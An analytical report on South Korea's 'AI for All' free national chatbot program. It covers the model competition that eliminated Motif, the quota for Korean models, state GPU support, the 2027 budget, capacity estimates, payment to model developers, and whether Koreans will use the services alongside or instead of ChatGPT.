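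Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 employees, took the vacant place. Its model, Motif 3, soon scored 47 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026). But on 18 August, the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three.

The scoring system largely explains this result. The evaluation allotted 40 of its 100 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts' assessments and 25 to users' assessments. The Artificial Analysis index accounted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index (47 to 31) became a 4-point lead in the competition (11.75 to 7.75). The gap between the best and worst companies in the user evaluation was 5 points, enough to cancel out that lead. Kim (2026) reported in *National AI Team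 Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'* that Motif finished with 65.8 points, including just 14.1 of the 25 from users.

Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif's technology was world-class but that it had done worse on usability and applicability, which he said made up the other 75 points. He was speaking loosely, since 15 of those points were for other benchmarks and 35 for experts' assessments. He also said that the gaps were so narrow that no single item had decided the result. Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of this, and Ryu said the suspicion had not affected the evaluation. *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026) reports that a panel of 185 members of the public did not change the outcome either.

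The ministry at first declined to publish each company's detailed scores, saying that small differences might unfairly hurt the companies. It relented within two days, after critics called the process a "blind evaluation", as reported in Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

A government that wants hospitals and public offices to use Korean AI has good reason to ask whether people find it useful, and a benchmark alone can't show that. But with margins this narrow, the result is weak evidence that Motif 3 is less suitable than its rivals for a national chatbot. Ten days later, two of the three operators, SK Telecom and KT, had it on their lists, so they evidently thought it suitable. Motif lost on its overall score rather than on independence, so under Lee Jong-geun's explanation its model can still count towards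 the 50%. Ryu had ruled out special help for Motif but said it could take part in other government programs, and AI for All is one of them.

The three remaining companies can each use 1,000 GPUs for the third round, at a cost of about 40 billion won per company for six months. Another elimination is due at the end of the year, but the competition may then change. Ryu said a new system would begin in 2027 and that it was uncertain whether the government would still choose two winners, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026).

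Cost is the main reason for the rethink. Science minister Bae estimated that developing a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos would take about 10,000 of the latest GPUs, ten times as many as each company now has. The GPUs would cost 3.5 trillion won, more than six times the project's original budget. The government and the companies were therefore discussing whether to concentrate resources instead of spreading them. A ministry official said several companies might form a joint venture, or one company might lead.

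Concentrating development could give Korea a stronger model, but it would make the quota harder to apply. The 30% minimum depends on several Korean developers having models worth using. If SK Telecom and LG built a large model together and SK Telecom used it in AI for All, the ministry would also have to decide whether to count it as SK Telecom's own model or another company's.

### The models in each service

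The operators announced the following models in August. Size here means the total number of parameters, where the developer's figure is public.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | SK Telecom | KT | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | main model | | |
| Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | KT | not given | | main model | |
| Kanana | Kakao | not given | | | yes |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | yes | | yes |
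| EXAONE | LG AI Research | not given | | | yes |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | not given | yes | | |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | not given | | yes | |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | yes | yes | |

Total size is a poor guide to what a model costs to run. Motif 3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides much of the model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses about 13.2 billion of its 314 billion parameters, or 4%, per token. The model still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, but it does far less arithmetic than a model of the same size that uses every parameter for every token.

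Upstage, Motif and LG AI Research each supply two of the three services, and no developer supplies all three. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao each use their own models but not one another's. No operator listed a foreign model in August. They may still use some for difficult tasks, but the announced line-ups suggest that most of the 20% allowance could go unused.

If the quota measures use, the line-ups also determine who benefits from the 30% minimum. Suppose each of the three services handled 100 units of use and gave other Korean companies only the required 30, split evenly between the developers on its list. LG would get 40 units, because it is the only other developer that Kakao named and one of three that SK Telecom named. Upstage and Motif would get 25 each. A large company would gain more than either start-up, though the order would change if Kakao added another developer or its service proved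 less popular.

The independence standard matters most for KT and Kakao. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has been through the project's second evaluation, but KT and Kakao are not in the competition. Kim and Han list both among the companies that the project had not selected. If Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 meets the standard, KT can use it for up to 70 units out of 100. If it does not, KT must give at least 50 units to qualifying models from Upstage and Motif, and it would be hard to call Mi:dm its main model. Kakao would similarly have to give half of its service to LG.

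## How does guaranteed demand reach Korean developers?

Guaranteed demand reaches Korean developers mainly as use of their models, and it is unclear how much money comes with it. The state supplies the three operators with GPUs and plans to help with their running costs from 2027. The quota requires the operators to use most of that computing power on Korean models. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao benefit directly, because each is both an operator and a developer. Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research depend on whatever terms they have agreed with the operators, which are not public.

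### From the ministry to a model

Suppose a woman in Busan asks KT's EeumCube how to renew her passport. KT's software picks a model to answer, say Upstage's Solar Pro 4, and runs it on a B200 GPU that the state has provided. She pays nothing, and KT doesn't have to buy the computing time. KT can probably count the answer towards the 30% it must allocate to other Korean companies' models. Upstage and KT decide between themselves whether Upstage earns anything.

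The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The state gives operators GPUs in 2026 | Ministry announcement |
| The state helps with running costs from 2027 | Ministry plan and budget proposal |
| Operators use mainly Korean models | Program rule |
| Operators use other Korean companies' models for at least 30% | Program rule, with the method of measurement unsettled |
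| Models from Upstage, Motif and LG appear in the services | Operators' announcements |
| Operators pay those developers | No published requirement or price |
| Developers receive data from users' conversations | Expectation, and a doubtful one for outside developers |
| Developers win other customers as a result | Expectation |

One selection criterion related more closely to developers' interests than the quota does. In the second round, the ministry also judged each applicant's plan for contributing to the AI ecosystem, as 안 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*. Such a plan could have promised fees or shared data to smaller firms. But the scores are secret, so outsiders can't tell what the winners promised or whether it helped them win.

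### The GPUs for the launch

The state is providing 512 B200 chips for 2026. The applicant ranked first gets 256 and the other two get 128 each. The ministry kept the ranking secret, so the public doesn't know which operator gets 256.

The total seems to have been fixed before the ministry knew how many operators there would be. In July, Nam wrote that "both operators" would get 256 chips each, which also makes 512. Choosing a third company therefore divided the same number of chips among more operators.

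Each finalist in the independent model project receives GPU time worth 40 billion won, which gives a rough guide to the value of this support. Choi Dong-won, who is in charge of AI infrastructure policy at the ministry, based that figure on rental prices, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. It works out at 80 million won per GPU per year. If the operators had all 512 GPUs from September to December at a similar price, the support would be worth about 14 billion won. This is small for a national service, but so far the support has only had to cover a closed beta test.

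An operator has to fit several companies' models onto its share of the chips. At one byte per parameter, one copy each of A.X K2, K-EXAONE 2.0 and Motif 3, three of the four models that SK Telecom announced, would take up 1,752 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone requires at least ten B200s. Even an operator with 128 chips has room for this, but it will need many copies of whichever model it uses most. Keeping a seldom-used model ready still ties up several chips, so the 30% rule makes an operator somewhat less efficient even if the outside models are free.

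The state also ties its help to a ranking made in August, before the public had used any of the services. If Kakao ranked second or third but its service became the most popular, it would have to serve the largest audience with half as many state chips as the top-ranked company. President Lee's idea of giving people coupons would change this, because the money would go to the services people chose to use.

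### The 250 billion won for 2027

The government's September budget proposal included a new item, 250 billion won for AI for All in 2027. *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* (손, 2026) gives its official name as "support for universal use of AI services by the whole nation". The item makes up 83% of the 2027 citizen-participation budget, which funds projects based on public suggestions. Its stated purpose is to narrow the digital divide. Any benefit to developers comes from the quota, which determines whose models the operators run with the money.

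Gong Jin-ho, the ministry's director of AI policy planning, said the sum included GPU rental and was enough to support the service. He expected it to cover about 2,000 B200s, which could serve around 10 million daily users, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

This works out at 25,000 won a year for each daily user the government hopes to reach, or roughly 2,100 won a month. The learners in Seoul's small subscription scheme get credits worth 21,000 won a month, ten times as much. The comparison makes AI for All look slightly cheaper than it is, because those credits buy services at retail prices, while the 250 billion won mostly pays for equipment and excludes whatever the operators spend themselves. Still, the difference shows why the government might prefer to rent chips.

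At the price implied by Choi's estimate, 2,000 GPUs would cost 160 billion won for the year, leaving 90 billion won for everything else, such as connecting agents to public services. Less would remain if AI for All paid higher rent than the model developers do. If the GPUs used up the whole budget, each would cost 125 million won a year.

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, but it is not clear whether the 250 billion won was kept in full. 박 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* that the ministry is to spend 9.4 trillion won on AI, and that AI for All is among the projects it wants to speed up. 연 (2026) reported in *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자* that the ministry's total budget is 81.5 billion won larger than the government had asked for. Neither report gives a separate figure for AI for All. The 250 billion won was probably kept, since the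 AI total hardly changed, but a total rounded to the nearest 100 billion won could hide a moderate cut or a transfer to another AI project.

Lawmakers had reason to look closely at AI for All because the National Assembly Budget Office had pointed out that it resembled two other government services: a platform for public complaints and applications, and an "AI citizen secretary" that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao. In November, however, the opposition was trying to cancel a different budget item, 6.8 billion won for a new team of officials who would build public AI services themselves.

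### Who pays the rest, and for how long?

Accounts differ on how much of the cost the state will pay. Nam wrote in July that operators would have to estimate their own numbers of users and questions and make "matching investments". After the selection, 안 reported that the state planned, from 2027, to support the costs of providing the service to everyone, which could mean all or some of those costs. Gong said the budget was sufficient, but he was talking about supporting the service, which could also mean paying only part of the cost.

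These accounts are compatible if the state pays for most of the GPUs and the operators pay for staff, marketing, their own applications and any extra chips. This is a guess, but it fits the ministry's wish that the operators find ways to earn money, which they would have little need to do if the state covered all their costs.

The division of costs matters most if the program succeeds, because the promise to users is unlimited while the 2027 budget is fixed. With 20 million daily users instead of 10 million, the state's contribution would fall to 12,500 won per user, and doubling the GPUs would cost another 160 billion won at Choi's price. Unless the government found more money, the operators would have to pay for the extra chips, make people wait or give them answers from smaller and cheaper models.

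The support has no clear end date, and the budget covers only 2027. Kim Yong-beom wanted the state to withdraw once the market was running, which might take two years or ten. Lee has since questioned whether a steady subsidy is a good idea. An operator considering a three-year contract with Upstage can therefore count on public money for only the first year.

### Why the capacity estimates are so far apart

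Nam calculated in July that 256 B200s could in theory serve 18.4 million people a day, or about 72,000 per GPU. Gong's figures for 2027 work out to only 5,000 per GPU. At Nam's ratio, 2,000 GPUs could serve 144 million people a day, almost three times the population of South Korea. The ministry is evidently planning for much heavier use, much slower models or both.

Nam started from an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 GPU produced about 10,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Meta. If each person receives 50 tokens per second, one GPU can answer 200 people at once, and 256 GPUs can answer about 51,000.

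Most users are not waiting for an answer at any given moment. Nam assumed that each user would ask four questions a day and get answers of 500 tokens each, for a total of 2,000 tokens, or 40 seconds of generation. He also assumed that peak demand would be six times the daily average. At the peak, one user in 360 would be receiving an answer, so 51,200 simultaneous answers would correspond to 18.4 million users.

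Running the same method in reverse shows how much use the ministry's ratio allows. The table keeps Nam's peak of six times the average and assumes 5,000 daily users per GPU.

| Tokens per second from one GPU | Tokens available per user per day | Answers of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Nam's figure) | 28,800 | about 58 |
| 5,000 | 14,400 | about 29 |
| 2,000 | 5,760 | about 12 |
| 1,000 | 2,880 | about 6 |
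| 694 | 2,000 | 4 |

If people used the service as lightly as Nam assumed, the ministry's figure would make sense only with models about 14 times slower than the one in the benchmark. Longer answers could explain much of the gap instead. If one of a person's four daily questions were difficult and took 5,000 tokens, the daily total would rise from 2,000 tokens to 6,500. The ministry's figure would then fit a speed of about 2,260 tokens per second. Agents would raise the daily total further.

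The effect of model size is harder to assess. Nam warned that Korean models with more than 500 billion parameters could sharply reduce the number of people each GPU can serve. But a mixture-of-experts model such as Motif 3 uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.3. However, it is too big for one chip, and exchanging data between chips takes time. It could run faster or slower than Nam's benchmark, depending on how well an operator sets it up.

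Nam's estimate also includes only the tokens a model writes. The model needs processor time to read the question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. An operator also needs spare chips for breakdowns and sudden surges in use. SK Telecom's telephone service will have to turn speech into text and back, perhaps on the same GPUs. The figure of 18.4 million is therefore better treated as an upper limit for short chats than as a forecast, and the ministry's more cautious ratio is the safer guide.

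That ratio is a little worrying for the launch. At 5,000 users per GPU, the 512 chips provided for 2026 could serve 2.56 million people a day, and an operator with 128 could serve 640,000. Kakao's messenger reaches most of the country, and if just 2% of the population tried Dr. TalkTalk on the same day, it would have about a million users. On Nam's assumptions, 128 GPUs would handle nine times that number, but Kakao might struggle if people held long conversations and it had only its state chips. The operators' own investment could matter more in December than later, when the state plans to rent almost four times as many GPUs.

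### What the outside developers get

Developers usually earn money from a model by charging for each token, but the quota doesn't guarantee them this income. At the tender briefing, a ministry official described three ways to use another company's model, each with different consequences for the developer.

If the operator uses a hosted model, the developer has to provide the GPUs and normally charges for the tokens. Users' questions pass through the developer's systems. If the operator downloads an open-weight model, it can run the model on the state's GPUs. The developer then won't see the questions, and it may earn nothing unless its licence requires payment for commercial use. For a closed model, the operator and the developer can negotiate a licence on any terms.

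The state supports operators with free GPUs, which makes hosted models less attractive to them. An operator can run a downloaded model on those GPUs at little extra cost, but would have to pay cash for tokens from Upstage. Cash support that operators could spend on either GPUs or tokens would not have this effect. The 2027 budget may allow more flexibility, but the only use of the money that Gong specified was GPU rental.

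The 30% rule gives the outside developers some bargaining power, because every operator needs at least one of them. Kakao named LG as its only outside developer, so LG may be able to ask for good terms. SK Telecom has three suppliers and can make them compete with one another. A start-up that badly wants to appear in a national service might accept very little or no payment.

If 10 million people each used 2,000 tokens a day, outside models produced 30% of those tokens, and operators paid 1,000 won (about 67 cents) per million tokens, the outside developers would together earn about 2.2 billion won a year in fees. At 6,500 tokens a day, they would earn about 7.1 billion. The price is invented, and the true one could be several times higher or lower. But LG and Upstage are each receiving GPU time worth about 40 billion won over six months through the independent model project, so fees from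 AI for All would have to be far higher than in this example to become their main form of state support.

The operators also have a reason to limit token use, because free users pay no fee and each extra token costs the operator money. They can save money by giving short answers or sending easy questions to small models. SK Telecom, for example, has released a model with 7 billion parameters alongside its larger ones. The quota guarantees other developers a share of the use, but total use can still be small.

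Companies can also benefit without supplying a main model. SK Telecom's bid partners included Elice Group, which sells AI infrastructure and software, and Liner, which makes an AI search service (박, 2026, *모두의 AI, SKT·KT·EST 도전…서비스가 당락 좌우*). A partner may receive some of the project's funding for building a feature or an agent. Joining the consortium could therefore be worth more to a small company than having its model answer 10% of the questions.

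The operators will probably keep most of the data, because they run the applications and hold users' accounts. If KT runs Solar Pro 4 on its own machines, Upstage will learn about the model's mistakes only if KT reports them. KT might do so, since it wants a better model, but it has less reason to share data that could also improve its own model, Mi:dm. Privacy rules could prevent either company from training on the conversations. Among Korean developers, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are therefore the most likely to gain data from free use.

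Many people who use Adot All or Dr. TalkTalk will never know which company's model replied. If KT replaced Upstage with another developer, KT would also keep the users.

A start-up could gain more from showing other customers that its model works on a national scale. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, thinks many capable Korean AI companies lack this kind of proof. He wants the government to become their first customer so that they have a sales record to show the next one, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. He would have public bodies buy existing Korean services and keep the government's own development of public chatbots to a minimum, because he fears it could take business away from private companies.

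AI for All only partly matches what Ko recommends. Private companies are building the services, but the state supports three large operators and relies on them to buy from smaller developers. Motif could then name SK Telecom and KT as users of its model. That is a respectable reference, but a public hospital might be more impressed if Motif had sold directly to another public hospital. The reference's value would also depend on whether the two companies used Motif 3 for real work or just enough to meet the quota.

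The same citizen-participation budget could create paying customers more directly. 손 reported that the education ministry would get about 20 billion won to support shared AI subscriptions for university students. A subscription brings revenue to the company that sells it, while giving an operator free GPUs doesn't necessarily bring revenue to the company whose model runs on them. If the money bought only Korean services, it could increase developers' sales more per won than AI for All does, although it would reach far fewer people.

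### Spending on building models

The ministry plans to spend much more on helping companies build models than on getting the public to use them. The following figures come from the September proposal, as itemised in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026).

| Item (billion won) | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI for All | no separate item | 250 |
| All AI services and applications, including AI for All | 1,207 | 1,861 |
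| Top-tier models and technology | 2,615 | 5,594 |
| of which GPUs | 2,084 | 3,850 |
| of which data | 30 | 800 |
| Ministry's whole AI budget | 5,094 | 9,421 |

The ministry proposed spending 2.7% of the AI budget on AI for All and 22 times as much on top-tier models and technology. Training data would cost more than three times as much as the chatbots for the whole population. The approved budget keeps this balance, with 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent, close to the proposed amount.

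Accounting explains part of the gap. Most of the GPU money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which companies can use for years, while AI for All would rent its chips for one year. Spread over five years, 3.85 trillion won is 770 billion a year, about three times the AI for All budget. The broader category of AI services also includes other projects that create demand for AI, such as help for regional industries. Model spending is three times the spending on that whole category, although a good part of the money for regional industries pays for research.

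Support for building models also reaches developers more directly, because the independent model project's three finalists, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, get GPU time without an operator first having to choose their models. SK Telecom benefits from both programs because it is also an operator. Its 1,000 GPUs for training are four or eight times as many as the state gives it for AI for All, depending on its ranking. KT and Kakao, which are outside the model competition, have more reason to value AI for All.

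A third source of help is open to companies outside both programs. In December 2025, the ministry invited applications to use 4,336 GPUs that the state had secured, including 2,040 B200s, about as many as AI for All would rent. Companies would pay 5–10% of the market price, and universities and research institutes would pay nothing, according to asiae.co.kr's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. At Choi's price, a company would pay 4 to 8 million won a year for a chip that normally rents for 80 million. A start-up that earned no fees from AI for All might still save a lot this way.

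The government is considering connecting the independent model project to a new effort to build a model that can compete with the world's best (강, 2026, *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*). According to 장, it plans to start with 7,000 GPUs it already has and 8,000 rented ones, then add the 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. AI for All could give the resulting model users from its first day. But a very large model might be too expensive for free, unlimited chat, and the operators might prefer a smaller version for most questions.

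Some in the industry think the government has the wrong balance between funding AI development and buying the results. According to 김, Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, argued after the budget passed that the government should judge its AI spending by how many companies grow and how much value they produce, and should actively create early demand. One reason to spend more on development is that a company can't sell a model that is too weak to use, and training a competitive one costs more than most Korean firms can afford. But once the state has paid for the GPUs and data, developers will still need customers for their models.

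## Will Koreans use it instead of ChatGPT?

Koreans probably won't replace ChatGPT with it for most of what they do now, although millions may use it as well. What the policy achieves will depend largely on how many do, because the state can supply the chips but can't make people use the app, and the quota sets shares rather than amounts. If the ministry counts questions and KT's EeumCube answers 10 million a day, other companies' models get at least 3 million of them, compared with at least 3,000 if it answers 10,000.

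### What Koreans use now

About half of South Korea's 51 million people used a generative AI app in February 2026, and nearly 23 million used ChatGPT, according to figures from the market research firm WiseApp-Retail reported by AFP. The firm estimated that by September, 30.75 million people, or about six in ten smartphone owners, used at least one of the ten leading apps (ZDNet Korea, *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개, 챗GPT 2470만 명보다 놀라운 건 사용시간 64% 폭증*, 2026). *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reports lower figures for October from Mobile Index, another measurement service.

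| Monthly app users (millions) | WiseApp-Retail, September | Mobile Index, October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.70 | 18.76 |
| Gemini | 9.87 | not given |
| Claude | 4.04 | 2.10 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.96 | not given |
| Grok | 1.29 | not given |
| Perplexity | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| Adot (SK Telecom's existing assistant) | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Wrtn (Korean) | 0.38 | not given |

The difference in months doesn't explain the gap, since Mobile Index put ChatGPT at only about 18 million users in September. WiseApp-Retail extrapolates from a panel of phone users and warns that its estimates may be inaccurate. Neither firm counts people who use AI only in a computer's browser, so both probably miss a lot of use at work.

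Korean chatbots are far behind ChatGPT on both counts. ChatGPT has almost 17 times as many users as Adot and Wrtn combined, according to WiseApp-Retail. Mobile Index found that Adot lost 42.5% of its users in a year, while ChatGPT gained 43.8%. But the WiseApp-Retail ranking covers only general chatbots with their own apps, so it leaves out AI features inside larger apps such as Naver's.

No Chinese chatbot made WiseApp-Retail's top ten. The tenth app had 320,000 users, so DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals each had at most about 1% of the country's AI app users. The ranking doesn't cover browser use or Chinese open-weight models inside Korean products, but it fits the earlier impression that officials worried mainly about American chatbots.

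Figures on payment are patchier. By November, Claude was well ahead of ChatGPT in the value of Korean card payments, although fewer people paid for it, according to 이데일리's *클로드, 국내 결제액 챗GPT 추월…유료 AI 시장 판도 변화* (2026). A fairly small group of people must therefore be spending a lot each. The share of Koreans who pay at all is much harder to estimate. The government counted about 21 million people who use AI without paying, as Kim and Han reported in July. Subtracting them from WiseApp-Retail's February figure for users, about half the population, leaves roughly 4.5 million who pay. Using the September figure instead leaves nearly 10 million. The two sources may define users differently, so neither estimate is very reliable.

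Koreans may also use the national chatbot alongside ChatGPT rather than instead of it. About 91% of ChatGPT app users also used the Naver app in October, 정 (2026) reported in *[IT돋보기] "韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용"*. That share had stayed at around 90% since the start of the year, even though ChatGPT's user numbers had grown by nearly a third. Naver is still useful for shopping, recent news and other people's reviews. A new Korean service could likewise be useful to people who also use ChatGPT, but they would then have no need to leave ChatGPT.

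### How good are the Korean models?

Science minister Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the services had aimed to match the free versions of foreign chatbots and had reached at least 90% of the performance of the paid ones. In an account of the meeting, 김 cites no test for this figure, which is hard to interpret without one. If a paid chatbot answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, a service with 90% of its performance would answer about 86 correctly and make nearly three times as many mistakes. On easy questions, people might not notice a difference.

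The independent scores described earlier rate models, not finished services. On Artificial Analysis's index, SK Telecom's main model scored well below Motif 3, which the company plans to run alongside it. Search results, memory and the choice of model for each question will also affect the answers people get, so the services could be better or worse than the index suggests.

A general index also can't show whether a model can correctly explain who qualifies for a Korean housing benefit or write a suitably polite letter to a landlord. The ministry's August evaluation included users' scores, but it compared Korean models with one another. Someone thinking of leaving ChatGPT would learn more from a blind test in which Koreans graded both services' answers to the same questions.

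The operators concede a gap between their services and foreign ones. Jung Jai-hun, SK Telecom's chief executive, said in September that Korean models still differed from foreign ones in performance but had become good enough for people to use without inconvenience, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *한자리 모인 SKT·카카오·KT 대표…'모두의 AI' 전략 공개 [현장]*. In October Lee Hong-cheol, who runs KT's agent business, called the quality of foreign services very good. Yoon Hyun-sang, who plans SK Telecom's assistant, said the big global companies were changing so fast that his company was following them, as 김 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*. Companies promoting a new product have little reason to invent such weaknesses, so the gap is almost certainly real, though we can't judge its size from these remarks.

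SK Telecom hopes to narrow the gap by sending each request to the Korean model best suited to the task. Kim Ji-hoon, the head of its AI business, said each model was good at a few things rather than everything, so one might draft job applications while another handled ordinary conversation. 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*, also reported that the company wanted to start by testing only Korean models, although the rules allow some use of foreign ones. That would give Korean developers more use, but SK Telecom would have no foreign model to fall back on for questions that none of the Korean models can handle.

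### How the operators hope to win people over

All three operators are focusing mainly on completing tasks for users, where they think foreign chatbots are weak. Lee Hong-cheol argued that foreign services were good at giving information but limited in acting on it in daily life.

SK Telecom is developing an agent that makes phone calls. The user picks a restaurant, and the agent calls it from the user's number, says that it is an AI agent and asks for a table. It can also ask about parking or whether dogs are allowed. This would work even for restaurants that don't take online bookings. In a prototype built with Goodoc, a medical app, the agent calls a hospital to find out how many people are waiting. Yoon said in October that these functions were still in development and that the company was looking at problems with identity checks, security and payment.

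KT has shown how its links with partner sites might work. On the price-comparison site Danawa, a shopper could ask for a comparison of window air conditioners by price and electricity use without leaving the page. KT is working on similar links with the fashion shop Musinsa and the property site Zigbang. It has also shown a service that reminds a delivery worker when a vehicle inspection is due and helps to book one.

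Kakao can offer the service through KakaoTalk, which has 49 million users, according to *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동* (박, 2026). Users can open it from their friends or chat list without installing anything. Kakao built it to run on the web, so other organisations could offer it too. Kakao vice president Kim Se-woong gave Government24, the state's online portal, as an example.

Access to government systems could be the program's biggest advantage over ChatGPT. The science and interior ministries plan 46 public AI services with 27 central and local bodies, 31 this year and 15 next year. The services include tax advice, health management and electronic certificates. People should be able to use them through apps and messengers they already have. ChatGPT can explain how to get a certificate, but it would need a connection to the government's systems to issue one. SK Telecom is combining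 Government24 with Pass, an identity-verification app, so that its users can complete the whole process in one place.

The operators don't control this advantage. Kim Ji-hoon said the public-service agent would depend less on how much information it held than on how well the government's systems connected to it. Officials could also later open the same connections to foreign chatbots, which might serve residents well but would remove one of the main reasons to choose a Korean service.

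The launch order doesn't help either, because general chatbots come first, and foreign services are strongest there. In September, Bae warned that people could be very disappointed by their first try if the services looked no different from what phone companies and platforms already offered. 김 (2026) reported his warning and the operators' targets in *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*.

### The target of 10 million users

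The program aims for at least 10 million monthly users, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*. The operators also have their own targets:

| Operator | At first | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 5 million by the end of 2026 | 10 million | |
| Kakao | 5 million by the end of 2026 | 10 million | 30 million in 2030 |
| KT | considering up to 5 million | capacity for up to 20 million | |

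Kakao aims to have about as many users in 2030 as the ten leading AI apps combined have now. The early goals look more realistic, even though a launch on 15 December leaves only 17 days of the year. A monthly user is anyone who opens a service at least once in the month. Kakao would need about one in ten KakaoTalk users to do that, and curiosity alone might be enough. SK Telecom would need users equivalent to 22% of the 22.5 million mobile lines it had in June.

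The program's reported user numbers will depend heavily on who counts them. SK Telecom says Adot already has 10 million monthly users (서, 2026, *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*), roughly nine times as many as either measurement firm finds for the app. The company may be including people who use Adot features in its other products. If it counted AI for All users the same way, it could reach the whole program's target with little new use. Outside firms will struggle to check, because rankings of chatbot apps don't include conversations inside KakaoTalk or over the phone.

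Monthly users would be a weak measure even if everyone counted them honestly, because the government could reach its target of 10 million while Koreans still did nearly all their chatting with ChatGPT. Mobile Index found that ChatGPT's Korean users spent an average of 163 minutes each in the app in October, or 51 million hours in total. If 10 million people used AI for All for only ten minutes each a month, their total would be 1.7 million hours, about 3% of ChatGPT's.

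Kim Ji-hoon prefers to look at how often an agent finishes a task and whether people come back. He said there are many ways to get someone to try a service once, but getting them to return within a week is much harder. If the operators published completion and return rates, those figures would be far more informative than visitor counts.

SK Telecom's survey of its own customers gives little idea of how many people will use its service. More than eight in ten of 1,064 subscribers said they intended to, 홍 (2026) reported in *SKT '모두의AI' 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"*. Saying yes to a free service doesn't commit anyone to using it, and the company's own target implies that far fewer people will. The respondents' reasons for choosing an AI service are more useful. They named accuracy and quality, where SK Telecom's chief executive admits a gap, and links to other services, where the company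 hopes to do better.

The closed beta hasn't yet produced public answers to any of these questions. According to *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026), its first testers came from the participating companies and public agencies. SK Telecom had said it would mainly check whether the quality of some important answers was satisfactory. The ministry is also running a red team, a group that deliberately attacks a system to find its faults. Apart from Bae's impression of the service, the published accounts give no results, such as how many tasks the agents completed or how many testers came back.

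Even good results would be limited evidence that Koreans will use the chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Employees of the companies building a service can find faults and report crashes, but they have professional and personal reasons to keep using it that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.

### Can convenience make up for a weaker model?

The national chatbot can probably replace ChatGPT for many everyday requests. Someone who wants a recipe or a reply to a wedding invitation doesn't need the world's best model, and may not bother to leave KakaoTalk to find one. A service that issues a certificate is also more useful than one that perfectly explains how to apply for it.

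The operators can also seek users who aren't already on ChatGPT. By WiseApp-Retail's count, more than 20 million smartphone owners don't use any of the leading AI apps in a given month. These people aren't used to a competing app, and some may prefer to make a phone call. If they became regular users, AI for All could create a lot of demand for Korean models without taking anyone away from ChatGPT.

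Pickle, a Korean app that carries out tasks, had 548,327 new installations in November, 19 times as many as in October and more than Gemini, according to 김 (2026), in *챗GPT·클로드 위협하는 '피클'···한 달 새 설치 19배 폭증, 제미나이 추월*. Koreans are evidently willing to try a new domestic service. But Pickle had only 577,000 monthly users, about a ninth of what Kakao and SK Telecom each want by the end of December. Many had just started using it, so it is too early to know whether they will stay. A Korean app can also run on foreign models, so its success wouldn't necessarily help the companies that the quota is meant to support.

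Adot is a more worrying precedent because it suggests that keeping users is harder than reaching them. SK Telecom could promote the app to its millions of phone customers, yet Adot lost more than 40% of its users in a year when AI use in general was growing fast. Adot All will have new models, telephone access and government links, which may make it much more useful.

Model quality also matters more for agents than for chatbots. Yoo Kyung-sang, head of SK Telecom's AI division, wrote in August that small errors can build up when an agent plans, searches, uses tools and acts in turn, as 안 (2026) reported in *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*. If a booking takes five steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 95% of bookings, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in only 77%. People who might hardly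 notice that difference between two chatbots would notice if nearly one restaurant booking in four went wrong.

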